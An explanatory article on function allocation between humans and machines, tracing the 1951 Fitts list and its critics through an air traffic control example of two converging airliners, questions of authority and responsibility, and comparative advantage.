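# Function allocation between humans and machines, from the Fitts list to levels of automation

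## What function allocation is

Function allocation is deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Anyone who designs a cockpit, a power-station control room or a car with driver assistance makes that decision, deliberately or not. Most people who study it work in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that deals with how people use equipment. Since the early 1950s they have proposed lists, scales and rules for making the decision well, and have argued about whether dividing up the work is the right way to think about the problem.

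The subject began in air traffic control, and one small problem from there is enough to introduce most of the ideas.

### Two converging aircraft

Two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet and 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute), one heading east and the other north. Their paths cross 60 nautical miles ahead of the eastbound aircraft and 62 ahead of the northbound one. If nobody intervenes, they will pass within about 1.4 nautical miles of each other in a little over seven and a half minutes. That is too close for trainees on the basic course at NATS, the British air traffic control company, who must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

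Several manoeuvres would resolve the conflict. One aircraft could climb or descend 1,000 feet, or the northbound aircraft could make a small detour and pass behind the eastbound one. With the detour, it would have to reach the crossing point about 53 seconds after the eastbound aircraft, instead of the current 15. A controller on the ground and a computer on the controller's desk must together produce one of these manoeuvres early enough for the pilots to fly it.

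Before the work can be divided, it has to be broken into functions. A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described without saying who or what does it. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), engineering psychologists typically find functions by working backward from the goal. Here, the aircraft will stay apart only if one of them receives an instruction. Before that, somebody or something has to choose a manoeuvre from a list of possible ones. The list is needed only if the aircraft are predicted to come too close, and that prediction depends on knowing where they are. In the order they are carried out, the five functions are to detect the aircraft, predict the conflict, list possible manoeuvres, choose one, and transmit it.

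The analyst decides how finely to divide the work into functions. *An approach to function allocation for the next generation air transportation system* works with three capabilities: identifying the current separation, predicting its loss, and finding changes of trajectory that restore it. That is enough detail for some purposes, but if listing options and choosing one are treated as a single function, the allocation looks the same whether the computer proposes manoeuvres or chooses one.

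Even a function that looks simple can depend on a judgement, such as someone's choice of how much separation to require between aircraft. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC), which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, is developing a control system named ARGOS. The requirements in MUAC's slides, *ARGOS*, are 5 miles of separation now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead, presumably because forecasts become less certain further ahead. By that standard, the two airliners must be predicted to pass nearly 8 miles apart, and a predicted gap of 6 miles counts as a problem.

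### Three ways to divide the job

With the functions on paper, the same job can go to the controller and the computer in quite different proportions.

| Function | Alerting | Advising | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the aircraft | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Predict the conflict | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| List possible manoeuvres | Controller | Computer | Computer |
| Choose one | Controller | Controller | Computer |
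| Transmit it | Controller | Controller | Computer |

Alerting is close to how most controllers work today. The computer flags the two airliners, and the controller thinks of a solution and speaks to a pilot. But since 2024 Maastricht has had a display that helps controllers resolve conflicts as well as spot them, according to *Solution space path planning* (2026). Carvell and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the limits of current tools when they describe them as predicting flight paths and identifying conflicts without suggesting what to do about them.

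When advising, the computer would show the controller a set of manoeuvres that keep the aircraft apart, and the controller would choose one. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation that runs the Maastricht centre, gives this as one of the aims for ARGOS in its *ARGOS Factsheet*. The *Automation roadmap* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, describes a similar arrangement in which automation does all the supporting calculations and the human makes the final decision.

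Delegating goes further, with the computer handling the conflict from start to finish while the controller watches and can override it. In one version in the European roadmap, the controller decides which aircraft the automation should guide. The Maastricht slides instead divide the work by difficulty, with full automation of separation in basic situations and automated support for decisions in complex ones.

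People who make public promises about automation rarely specify which column of the table they mean. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration launched an $875 million effort in September 2026 to manage the country's airspace with the help of AI, and that critics said it would not solve bigger problems in air traffic control. In *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would assist controllers without replacing them and would stay under human oversight. In *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026), Congressman Don Beyer said that a conversation with the agency's head had eased some of his doubts about a new AI tool at Washington-area airports. But a controller oversees the computer in all three columns. The columns differ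 in what the controller does during the seven and a half minutes, which the phrase "human oversight" does not specify.

### Some terms

The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system while it works. Here that is the controller. (The pilots are operators too, of their own aircraft, but the example treats them mainly as the people who receive the instruction.)

Automation is a machine carrying out, partly or fully, a function that a person did or could do. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a similar standard definition. Because the machine may carry out the function only partly, a system that alerts an air traffic controller counts as automation, even though the controller makes every decision about where the aircraft go. A function can also count as automated if no person ever performed it, as long as a person could. So if you know only that a system is automated, you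 can infer very little about how much of the job is left for the operator.

An allocation is static if the designers fix it before the system goes into use, and dynamic if it can change while the system runs. An alerting tool with no other mode has a static allocation. The European version of delegating is dynamic, since the controller can keep one aircraft and hand over another. The roadmap also describes a more automated mode in which the system suggests handing back some of the work when it detects that it may be about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

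Delegating is also a case of supervisory control, in which a machine controls a process by itself for a time while a person sets its goals, watches it and sometimes overrides it. This changes the person's job rather than simply shrinking it. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warns that automation may turn an active controller into a monitor, "something people are not particularly good at doing". It wants designers to ask first why they should automate a particular function at all.

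### Ability, authority, responsibility and influence

The question of who is "in control" of an automated system has at least four answers, which can involve different parties, although people often ask it as if it had only one.

Ability is having the means and skill to perform a function, and authority is the right to decide. Carvell and colleagues tested two prototype programs, Hawk and Falcon, that steer simulated aircraft through exercises from the NATS course while human instructors grade them. The programs can choose and issue manoeuvres, well or badly, but the tests gave them no authority over real traffic. A person can also have authority without ability. A controller who has the right to override the computer but has not been following the two airliners may be unable to work out a safe alternative in the time left.

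Authority can also shift in the last seconds before a possible collision. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that works independently of the ground and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously near. Near Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while their TCAS was telling them to climb. The crew descended. The other aircraft also descended, following its own TCAS, and the two collided. *AIRHILT* (2025) cites the accident as reinforcing the rule that a TCAS instruction must always take precedence over the controller's. TCAS, which is in none of the table's columns, therefore makes the final decision about the two airliners if every function in the table fails.

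Responsibility is being answerable for the result, and it need not sit with whoever does the work. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, tried to measure the effects of separating the two. (They use "authority" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean having the task of carrying out an action.) They simulated three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with three flight crews and one controller. They combined five ways of assigning the work between air and ground with five ways of assigning responsibility for it, giving 25 allocations. In 20 of these, one party is responsible for some block of work that another carries out. The responsible party then has to get information about that work and monitor it, and a plan that lists only who does what omits this monitoring.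 When they added up the work and the monitoring, they found that the total load on each party depended more on who was responsible than on who was doing the task.

That result calls for caution because the link between mismatch and monitoring was assumed in the model. The simulation automatically created a monitoring action at every mismatch, and its simulated people never made errors or fell behind. It can still show how much monitoring accumulates, who has to do it and when. In the case of the two airliners, if the computer chooses and transmits the manoeuvre but the controller answers for any loss of separation, a careful controller will check every choice, which brings back some of the work that delegation was supposed to remove. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* covers a later talk in which Pritchett made the legal and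 ethical gap between authority and responsibility in aviation rules a central theme.

A reasonable rule of thumb is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, makes finer distinctions by also including autonomy and accountability.

The last of the four, influence, is how much the result would have changed if a given party had acted differently. It is the hardest to judge from a design. In the advising column, the controller has the authority to choose, and probably the responsibility too. But the computer might list only two manoeuvres, a descent for the eastbound aircraft and a descent for the northbound one, and the controller might accept whichever is on top. The aircraft would then have flown differently if the programmers had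 included the detour or sorted the list another way, but perhaps not if a different controller had been at the desk. A controller who often rejects the whole list and works out something better has far more influence, although the entries in the table are the same in both cases.

### Who is optimizing?

Optimization is selecting, from the possible outcomes, ones that rank high on a criterion, which is a standard by which one outcome counts as better than another.

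All the manoeuvres for the two airliners satisfy the separation rule, so choosing between them requires another criterion. A detour adds distance, but a bigger one leaves a wider margin if the wind forecast is wrong. A descent adds almost no distance but may burn more fuel, since jets tend to be less efficient lower down. Possible criteria include fuel, delay, margin and the controller's workload, and the best manoeuvre by one won't always be the best by another.

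The two programs in the NATS trials show how easily this is missed. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights and keeps adjusting them to find plans that are safe and get the aircraft to their exits efficiently. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn largely from interviews with experts, although some of its rules are also meant to shorten the route. Either program could do the computer's share under delegating, and the column would read "Computer" five times either way. Yet Falcon searches for a good result as it runs, whereas a fair part of any steering by Hawk was done earlier by the experts and the people who wrote down their rules.

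So a complete account of who performs each function can still leave open which party steers the result towards a target. It might be the controller, the computer, whoever chose the criterion, or some mixture of them. Schemes for allocating functions were designed for other purposes, and it is not obvious that any of them can be used to identify that party.

### Why the subject began in aviation

Before and during the Second World War, engineers mostly worked on making equipment mechanically efficient, while psychologists worked on selecting and training people to use it. Paul Fitts headed the psychology branch of the US Army Air Forces' medical laboratory at Wright Field, and his *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) described how this division of work affected pilots. It quotes one pilot on landing by instruments. In the few seconds after passing the last radio marker,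 the pilot had to lower the wheels, change the propeller pitch, drop the flaps, make radio calls and hold the aircraft on a radio beam. The pilot said that nine times out of ten you get the wheels and flaps down and "wind up off the beam".

Fitts's group responded with experiments on dials, knobs and displays to fit the machine to the person. In these experiments, they still assumed that the person should be doing the task.

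Air traffic after the war made the assumption harder to keep. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) reported in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* that aircraft from widely scattered places all needed the same few runways, and that controllers kept them apart by stacking them in holding areas, with delays that occasionally lasted several hours. Sending an aircraft elsewhere prevents a collision but delays it, so safety and efficiency conflicted. During the Berlin Airlift of 1948 and 1949, aircraft took off three or four minutes apart, and Fitts and a colleague concluded that the main limit on traffic was the pilots' inability to hold that spacing along the air corridors. The airlift's staff mostly agreed, and did not blame the radar at the destination.

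Meanwhile, radar, automatic pilots and early computers were making it possible for planners to assign the work to machines. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the next American system and paid for the 1951 report, had to decide which equipment was worth developing. Fitts and colleagues pointed out that this decision depended on the answer to a question engineers had seldom asked psychologists: "What should men do and what should machines do?"

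## The 1951 list of what humans and machines do better

Fitts and colleagues answered their own question in a seven-page chapter, the third in an 84-page research plan. Near the end, they listed eleven short statements, six about what people do better and five about what machines do better. Later writers mostly cite only these statements, calling them "the Fitts list". The rest of the chapter contains a forecast, an argument about whether people should monitor machines or machines should monitor people, and many doubts about the list.

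The list is named after Fitts, though he claimed less credit than that suggests. Ten psychologists from eight laboratories wrote the report, with Fitts as editor, for the Air Navigation Development Board under the National Research Council's committee on aviation psychology. They visited air traffic facilities and manufacturers in the summer of 1950, wrote a first draft in ten days in late August, and revised it three times with help from more than 25 outside experts. They declined to assign credit for individual chapters, so the report doesn't show who wrote the list.

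The board wanted to know what research to pay for, and the psychologists proposed nine objectives. The first was to find out how well people and machines perform the critical functions of air traffic control, since designers had few rules for choosing between them. The list was therefore a provisional answer to a question the psychologists wanted the board to investigate properly. They warned that some of their statements rested on fairly complete information and others on little better than informed opinion.

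### Four roles for the operator

Before comparing abilities, the psychologists described four roles that people might have in a future system.

With fully automatic control, people build and maintain the system but don't operate it. With automatic control and human monitoring, the machinery does the work while a person watches it and takes over in an emergency. A semi-automatic system does most of the work, but people routinely perform certain critical functions, particularly ones that need reasoning, judgement and planning. Finally, people might still do most of the critical tasks, much as controllers did in 1951, but with better computers, displays and communication links.

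In the example of the converging airliners, the controller has the assisted role whether the machine alerts or advises, and the monitoring role when the controller delegates the task to it. The four roles are therefore fairly coarse, but they show that the psychologists thought of automation as a matter of degree long before anyone put the degrees on a numbered scale.

Fitts and colleagues said that they did not consider all four equally feasible or desirable. They had particular doubts about monitoring.

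### Why machines should monitor people

Someone monitoring equipment that nearly always works has to act quickly and well when it fails. The psychologists thought people would be bad at this. They cited work by Norman Mackworth, who had studied people watching for rare signals, and wrote that during long periods of inactivity people become inattentive and bored, and sometimes fall asleep.

An alarm could alert the controller when the computer fails, but a controller who had only been watching the computer would not know where the aircraft were or what they had just been doing. He or she would have to find that out before making sensible decisions about traffic. To be useful in an emergency, the controller has to follow the traffic closely all the time, even though the job gives very little reason to do so.

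The psychologists concluded that an operator's tasks should provide activity and be interesting in themselves. Activity keeps people alert and helps them learn and stay proficient.

The psychologists then proposed that machines monitor people, reversing the usual arrangement. Railways already did something like this, since people kept the trains moving while mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions. For air traffic, the psychologists wanted equipment that would make it impossible for a pilot or controller to break a basic safety rule, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

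The 1951 proposal goes further than the safeguards around the two airliners. A controller can ignore a conflict alert, and a crew can disobey a TCAS instruction, as one did at Überlingen. The proposed equipment would have the authority to block unsafe instructions. The controller would still choose among the remaining manoeuvres, for example to reduce delay or shorten a route.

Fitts and his colleagues were not entirely consistent about how much of this they knew. They treated the case for active and interesting work as well supported in the chapter, but in their research programme they listed the claim that people cannot monitor automatic equipment efficiently as a hypothesis, and suggested testing it in power plants and military lookout posts. They conceded that people already monitored electrical substations, and that in special cases a person might be more dependable than a machine. Morris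 Viteles, who chaired the committee, warned in the foreword that readers might question the whole view. Experimenters have since tested it many times.

### The eleven statements

The list itself fits in a small table. The two columns are separate lists, so the entries in a row are not opposites.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
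| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Detection was the human strength for which Fitts and colleagues had the firmest evidence. A person can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and the ear can almost pick up the random collisions of air molecules. No microphone of the time did as well at such low energies. But Fitts and colleagues claimed this advantage mainly for the faintest signals a person can detect, and they added that machines can respond to wavelengths outside the human range.

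The 1951 report rated people above machines in perception because people can recognise things under changing conditions. You know your own car in different lights, from different angles and under different amounts of dust, although the pattern of light reaching your eyes is never quite the same. No engineer had built an instrument that versatile. For judgement, the report described an experienced controller who faces an emergency unlike any earlier one but can draw on similar cases, including some the controller has only heard about. Its example of inductive reasoning, which means forming a new principle from many observations, was the original idea behind Einstein's theory.

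Unlike the match, this evidence consists of things that people could do and no machine could do yet, so it reflects the limits of 1951 machines at least as much as human abilities.

On the machine side, the only measurements concern speed. Even under ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal. Pilots took far longer in a 1947 in-flight experiment. The experimenters blindfolded and disoriented them, then let them see either the instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. On average, the pilots began moving the controls after 1.55 seconds when they used the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they looked at the ground.

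These times include working out which way up the aircraft was, so they measure much more than reflexes. The psychologists said an automatic pilot would respond much more quickly, but didn't give a figure. How much the difference matters also depends on the job. A delay of a second and a half hardly matters for the two converging airliners, which have more than seven minutes, but it could matter a great deal in the last moments of a landing.

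For the other machine strengths, the psychologists relied on general knowledge about people. Machines make fewer errors in routine work and do not get bored. People find it hard to clear their minds of one set of facts before taking in the next. It can also be hard to tell whether someone has noticed and remembered a fact, so controllers often ask pilots to confirm critical information. People also work effectively on only one demanding problem at a time, and the psychologists thought the only way around that limit was to add more people.

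Two remarks by Fitts and his colleagues are relevant to who determines a machine's results. On flexibility, they wrote that a machine will attempt only "as many different kinds of solutions as its designer planned for". On computation, they wrote that a machine can examine all the possible deductions from a set of postulates and act on the valid ones, but that the postulates "must be built into the machine".

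As with Hawk in the NATS trials, a machine can perform a function well while following choices that people made earlier. The eleven statements compare abilities and leave this out. The first remark also holds up less well today than the second, because the designers of a machine that learns from examples do not plan each kind of solution, although they still choose what to train it for.

The chapter has a section on overload, but the list does not include it. Automatic dial telephone systems had broken down completely in disasters, and informed people thought that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. The psychologists suggested that people may sometimes do better than machines under overload, even if the machines normally do better. They wanted researchers to test systems to the point of breakdown, because a comparison under light traffic could favour the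 wrong one. They admitted that the evidence was sketchy. Some people also break down under extreme stress, and the telephone example compares actual machine failures with how people might have performed.

The list differs between the report's summary and its chapter. The summary counts speed and power separately, so it gives machines six strengths instead of five. It also gives "memory" as the last human strength, where the chapter has judgement. These differences are small, but they make it hard to treat the chapter's eleven statements as a carefully worked-out classification.

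### Skills, costs and other doubts

Just before comparing people and machines, Fitts and colleagues admitted that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Their caution was justified, since people now disagree with half of the human column. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (2015), de Winter and Hancock put the eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries, who on the whole judged machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory.

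A survey like this measures what people believe about machines rather than what machines can do. De Winter and Hancock also pointed out that the 1951 authors anticipated some of the apparent disagreements. The remark about wavelengths that people cannot see or hear is probably an example, since a respondent thinking of an infrared camera would contradict the list but agree with the chapter.

The psychologists also worried about lost skill. Pilots who rely too much on the autopilot or routinely use automatic landing equipment may become worse at flying or landing by hand. This makes their warning about emergencies more serious, because an operator who has to take over from a failed machine may be out of practice as well as out of touch with the situation.

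Equipment could also affect skills in less obvious ways. Controllers had recently received new flight progress boards, and most centres had arranged them so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore give less help and learned less on the job. The psychologists thought the Civil Aeronautics Administration might soon have to open special schools to make up for the lost training.

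They also did not expect automation to eliminate human error. People would still have to maintain and calibrate the equipment, and a calibration mistake could have much the same consequences as an operator's mistake.

The psychologists mentioned money only briefly. They wrote that for any fixed budget there is probably one combination of people and machines that gives the greatest efficiency, but they did not try to work out how to find it. Finding it would require a way to measure efficiency and weigh it against safety. They called the choice of such criteria a crucial problem and gave it an appendix. Their first research objective included the question of how to measure human performance so that it could be meaningfully compared with a machine's. This question is awkward for the list, because saying that one surpasses the other assumes a common measure.

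The chapter also contains another way of dividing work, which has had much less attention. The psychologists wrote that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make a decision, and that decisions should be made close to the source of the information. Pilots know about their fuel and any ice on the aircraft, so they should make immediate decisions about flying it. Controllers know about traffic and weather over a wide area, so they should plan and coordinate the flow. The psychologists discussed this principle mainly for dividing work among people, but they introduced it as applying to people and machines as well. It can lead to a different division of work from the list. For instance, a computer might be better than the controller at comparing manoeuvres, but if only the controller has heard that one crew wants to avoid a storm, the controller is better placed to choose.

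### How the list became a rule

Fitts and colleagues called their comparisons a starting point. They wrote that they needed much more specific information about human abilities before they could determine the best division of labour.

However, designers can easily turn the list into a rule and give each function to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. The psychologists leaned toward this rule themselves, observing that a decision to develop a machine usually implies a decision that the machine can do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person. But they also gave reasons for making exceptions. For example, an operator might need some work to stay alert, even if a machine could do that work better.

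Later descriptions of the list tended to leave out the exceptions. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, a 1983 report by Pulliam, Price and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, began its history of allocation methods with a table of human and machine capabilities that Fitts had proposed in 1951 to support decisions about automation. It also named several longer lists that other writers had produced since then. A provisional summary by ten people was thus presented as one man's tool for designers, the first of several. Pulliam and colleagues found no reported case of a proven method for allocating control functions, whether it used a list or anything more elaborate.

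The list is also known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The nickname first appeared in 1970 and became more common in the 1980s, according to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Some writers later replaced "men" with "humans", which gives HABA-MABA. The original wording was that people "appear to surpass present-day machines" in certain respects. The nickname leaves out "appear", which expressed doubt, and "present-day", which limited the comparison to machines of the time.

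De Winter and Dodou explain that, read literally, the list means designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. The rule has attracted strong objections, but according to a 1997 review they cite, the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. They also quote the psychologist Peter Hancock's complaint that people cite the 1951 report far more often than they read it.

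Fitts turned against the list before it got its nickname. In 1962 he wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list", and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

An argument from the same work may help explain why. Fitts reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a machine that performed the function at least as well. Being unable to build the machine "simply indicates our ignorance of the answers to fundamental problems of psychology". If he was right, the human column mostly lists what psychologists could not yet explain, and it should get shorter as they learn more.

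## Assigning each function to whoever does it better

Designers who turn the 1951 list into a rule follow a procedure with three steps:

1. List the functions that the system must get done.
2. For each function, compare how well a person and a machine would perform it.
3. Give the function to the better performer.

The procedure seems to work well for the two converging airliners. The computer predicts the closest approach faster and more accurately than a controller, and it can work through hundreds of possible manoeuvres in the time a person needs for one or two, so it gets both functions. If the designers accept the Fitts list's claim that humans have better judgement, they leave the choice of manoeuvre to the controller. The result is very similar to the advising arrangement.

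But each step is harder than it looks, and the last can lead to a bad result even when the designers do the first two perfectly.

### Listing the functions

A function name like "choose a manoeuvre" covers many different jobs. It can mean picking the most efficient of several safe options on a clear night with two aircraft in the sector. The job is different on a stormy afternoon, when a dozen aircraft are avoiding the same clouds and one crew is worried about fuel, and whether a human or a machine does it better may change too.

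Hancock and Scallen made this objection in general form in 1996. De Winter and Dodou quote their view that the allocation problem is "chronically underspecified" at every point in the design process, because designers never know enough about the situation to describe every task in the terms of the Fitts list. A designer can respond by splitting the function into a calm version and a stormy one. But then there are calm nights with a radio failure, and so on. (Letting the division change during operation helps, but somebody still has to specify when it should change.)

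The functions also affect one another. A controller who has predicted a conflict knows more about the traffic when choosing a manoeuvre than one who has just received an alert. So how well the controller chooses may depend on how the other functions are assigned.

Interactions between functions can greatly increase the number of tests needed. If the five functions in the airliner example were independent, the designers would need ten measurements, one for the person and one for the machine on each function. But five functions can be divided between two parties in 32 ways, and if the functions interact, the designers might have to test all 32 as complete systems. Nobody tests every possible division for a system of realistic size.

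### Comparing people with machines

Comparing a person with a machine requires a common measure, as the 1951 psychologists recognised. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that looking for such a measure was a mistake. He wrote that the facts in all versions of the list were correct, but he objected to the comparison. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility. Jordan concluded that the two are complementary, so designers should work out how to combine them instead of asking which is better.

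To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person in terms that also fit the machine, such as speed and accuracy. Jordan thought this decided the comparison in the machine's favor in advance. To the extent that a person becomes comparable to a machine, he wrote, "we do not really need him any more", since a machine can do the work. Engineers who follow this reasoning to its conclusion will try to "design the man out of the system".

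De Winter and Dodou point out that Jordan's own sentence about flexibility and consistency compares people with machines, and they count it as a reduced version of the Fitts list.

People worried about describing humans as machines before Jordan's paper. The foreword to the report by Fitts and colleagues quotes one of the report's reviewers, Thomas Gordon, who pointed out that a person's actions are not always simply a function of incoming information and warned against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of behaviour in human engineering.

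Fitts's 1962 argument, that anyone who understands how a person performs a function could presumably build a machine to do it, leads to the same conclusion as Jordan's. James Reason, a psychologist known for his work on human error, stated the problem as a paradox in 1987: a machine should perform any task that someone can describe exactly, while a task that nobody can describe exactly needs the "ill-defined flexibility" of a human being. The comparison step then serves no purpose, because the machine gets every function for which a proper comparison is possible and the person gets the rest.

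This argument is a good reason not to treat the human column as permanent, but it doesn't rule out comparing humans with machines, because we can measure a performance without describing how it is produced. An airline can compare two pilots' landings without a theory of how either of them lands. The instructors in the NATS trials graded Hawk and Falcon without a mathematical model of a controller.

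The other half of the paradox, that a machine cannot perform a function nobody can specify, has not held in practice. The 1951 chapter's example of human perception was recognising a familiar car under a layer of dust. Nobody has ever written down exactly how people do this, but machines that learn from examples can recognise cars.

De Winter and Dodou reply instead that the paradox is fallacious, because the list gives people some strengths that nobody can describe mechanistically. This defence is weaker than it sounds. The 1951 psychologists reported only that nobody had yet built a machine with those strengths, so the defence would fail if engineers built one.

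Part of the paradox survives machine learning. If designers can score a function reliably enough to compare a person with a machine, engineers can often use the same score to train a better machine. A comparison that finds people better at the function can therefore help engineers remove that advantage. This is most likely when scoring is cheap and quick, and much less likely when experts need a week to agree on whether the work was good.

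### Giving the function to the winner

Even when designers have a sound list of functions and an honest comparison, the rule does not cover functions that humans and machines both do well, or that neither does well. De Winter and Dodou credit this objection to Clegg and colleagues (1989) and to Price (1985), who had also worked on the 1983 nuclear report.

If neither the human nor the machine performs a function well enough, assigning it to the better of the two does not make the system acceptable. Suppose neither air traffic controllers nor computers could reliably separate aircraft that are 30 seconds from a collision. The designers would then have to arrange the traffic so that this function is rarely needed.

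If the human and the machine both perform a function well enough, the difference between them may not matter. A computer might predict the gap between the two airliners to within a tenth of a mile and a controller to within half a mile. The predicted gap is 1.4 miles and the minimum is 5, so both would detect the conflict. The designers could reasonably decide on other grounds, for example by leaving some predictions to the controller to maintain the skill.

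Cost is another of those grounds. A machine that is slightly better at a function but costs ten times as much is usually a bad purchase. Alphonse Chapanis, one of the ten psychologists who wrote the 1951 report, had criticised the approach in print by 1965. De Winter and Dodou cite him, Price and several others on the many things the Fitts list omits, including economics, maintenance, motivation, differences between individuals and the organisation in which people work. Fitts and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that most design questions involve weighing engineering, human and economic factors.

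Even if cost, motivation and the rest made no difference, the rule would still have a more basic fault. It assigns each function separately, although the performers have limited time to spend on all of them.

Suppose a machine can do either 10 routine checks or 2 hard cases in a minute, and a person can do 1 of either. The machine is better at both. Two hard cases arrive every minute, and the machine or the person must handle them. Any time left over goes to routine checks, and the aim is to do as many of those as possible.

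Under the rule, the machine gets both functions. It spends the whole minute on the two hard cases and does no checks. If the designers let the otherwise idle person help, the total rises to one check. But they could also give one hard case to the person:

| Who takes the two hard cases | Checks by the machine | Checks by the person | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takes both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
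| One each | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The person is half as fast as the machine at hard cases, but giving the person one of the two hard cases raises the number of checks the system completes from one to five. A hard case takes the machine half a minute, in which it could do five checks, and takes the person a minute, in which they could do only one. In general, if the machine takes *h* of the two hard cases, where *h* is between 1 and 2, the system completes 9 − 4*h* checks, so moving a hard case from the machine to the person adds four checks.

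Since the early nineteenth century, economists have used the idea of comparative advantage to explain why a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything. For function allocation, the idea means that designers have to ask what else the human and the machine could each do with the time.

This result depends on the numbers, so designers should be careful about relying on it. If they buy a second machine, the two machines together can do both hard cases and 10 checks a minute. If the system needs only 10 checks a minute, the person adds nothing. If more checks are always useful, the person should still take a hard case, which raises the total from 11 to 15. The argument therefore justifies a role for the person only while machine time is scarce compared with the useful work available. Computing time is often cheap, and copying a program is easier than training another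 controller.

The time it takes to hand over work can also cancel the gain. If the machine needs more than 24 seconds to explain a case to the person, it loses more than four checks and would do better to handle the case itself. The example also assumes the person's answers are as good as the machine's. Where a wrong answer could cause a collision, a small difference in error rates could easily matter more than a few extra checks.

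The advantage can also reverse. If engineers improved the machine until it could do 20 hard cases a minute but still only 10 checks, it would be better for the person to do the checks and leave the hard cases to the machine. So there is no general reason for people to end up with the difficult or interesting work.

The example also fills a gap in Jordan's argument. He thought people and machines were complementary because they could not be compared. Here the designers compare them on a single scale and the machine does better on both counts, yet the two still achieve more together.

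### The list as a theory of what gets automated

De Winter and Dodou know most of these objections but defend the list as a scientific theory that explains or predicts which functions people have already automated, rather than as a guide for engineers. They judge it against six standards for theories, borrowed from cognitive science, which include plausibility, simplicity and agreement with the data. They think it arguably meets all six.

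Their main evidence is that designers of real systems tend to divide work roughly in line with the list. Designers automate routine tasks first. Computers collect data and run automatic controls, while operators diagnose problems, plan and make decisions.

De Winter and Dodou also argue that the more elaborate methods are more detailed but narrower. A 2008 model, for example, sets the timing of messages to a driver by estimating the driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road. It gives a precise number, but they doubt that the calculation holds outside the laboratory, and it doesn't help someone designing a control room. The Fitts list can be applied to both driving and control rooms, though only crudely.

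De Winter and Dodou find a regularity in the list, which is that people automate a function if the machine surpasses the human and otherwise don't. This seems right as a rough description of the first sixty years of automation, but it has some problems as a theory. To test it, researchers would need to measure both performers before the decision to automate, across many systems, including some whose designers decided against automation. De Winter and Dodou mostly point to the present division of work. But people's idea of what machines are good at comes partly from looking at what machines already do. The 1951 psychologists themselves wrote that machines excel "in the kinds of things we have already turned over to them".

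The regularity also has exceptions, and they don't look random. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one at Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. The group partly automated a basic step in making charts once Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The model only had to be good enough, and presumably quicker or cheaper, rather than better than Epoch's designers. In other cases, laws or questions of responsibility keep a person in a job that a machine could do better.

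A version with "good enough and cheaper" in place of "better" would probably predict more decisions. It would also need facts about prices and standards, which vary between workplaces, so it would lose some of the simplicity that de Winter and Dodou admire. Their defence shows why the list has lasted, which was the question in their title, but it gives a designer very little reason to follow the rule.

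### The human column in late 2026

De Winter and Dodou thought in 2011 that the list still held up reasonably well, because operators of highly automated systems were still the ones who recognised patterns, improvised and reasoned inductively. Respondents to de Winter and Hancock's 2015 survey disagreed with half of the human column but still thought people were better at improvising, induction and judgement. The survey records what people believed a decade ago, and AI has since posed a much stronger challenge to the human advantage in induction and judgement.

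Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. Machines have long been able to do this in the basic sense, since machine learning consists of forming general rules from examples. But the example Fitts and colleagues gave was the original idea behind Einstein's theory, which is a higher standard.

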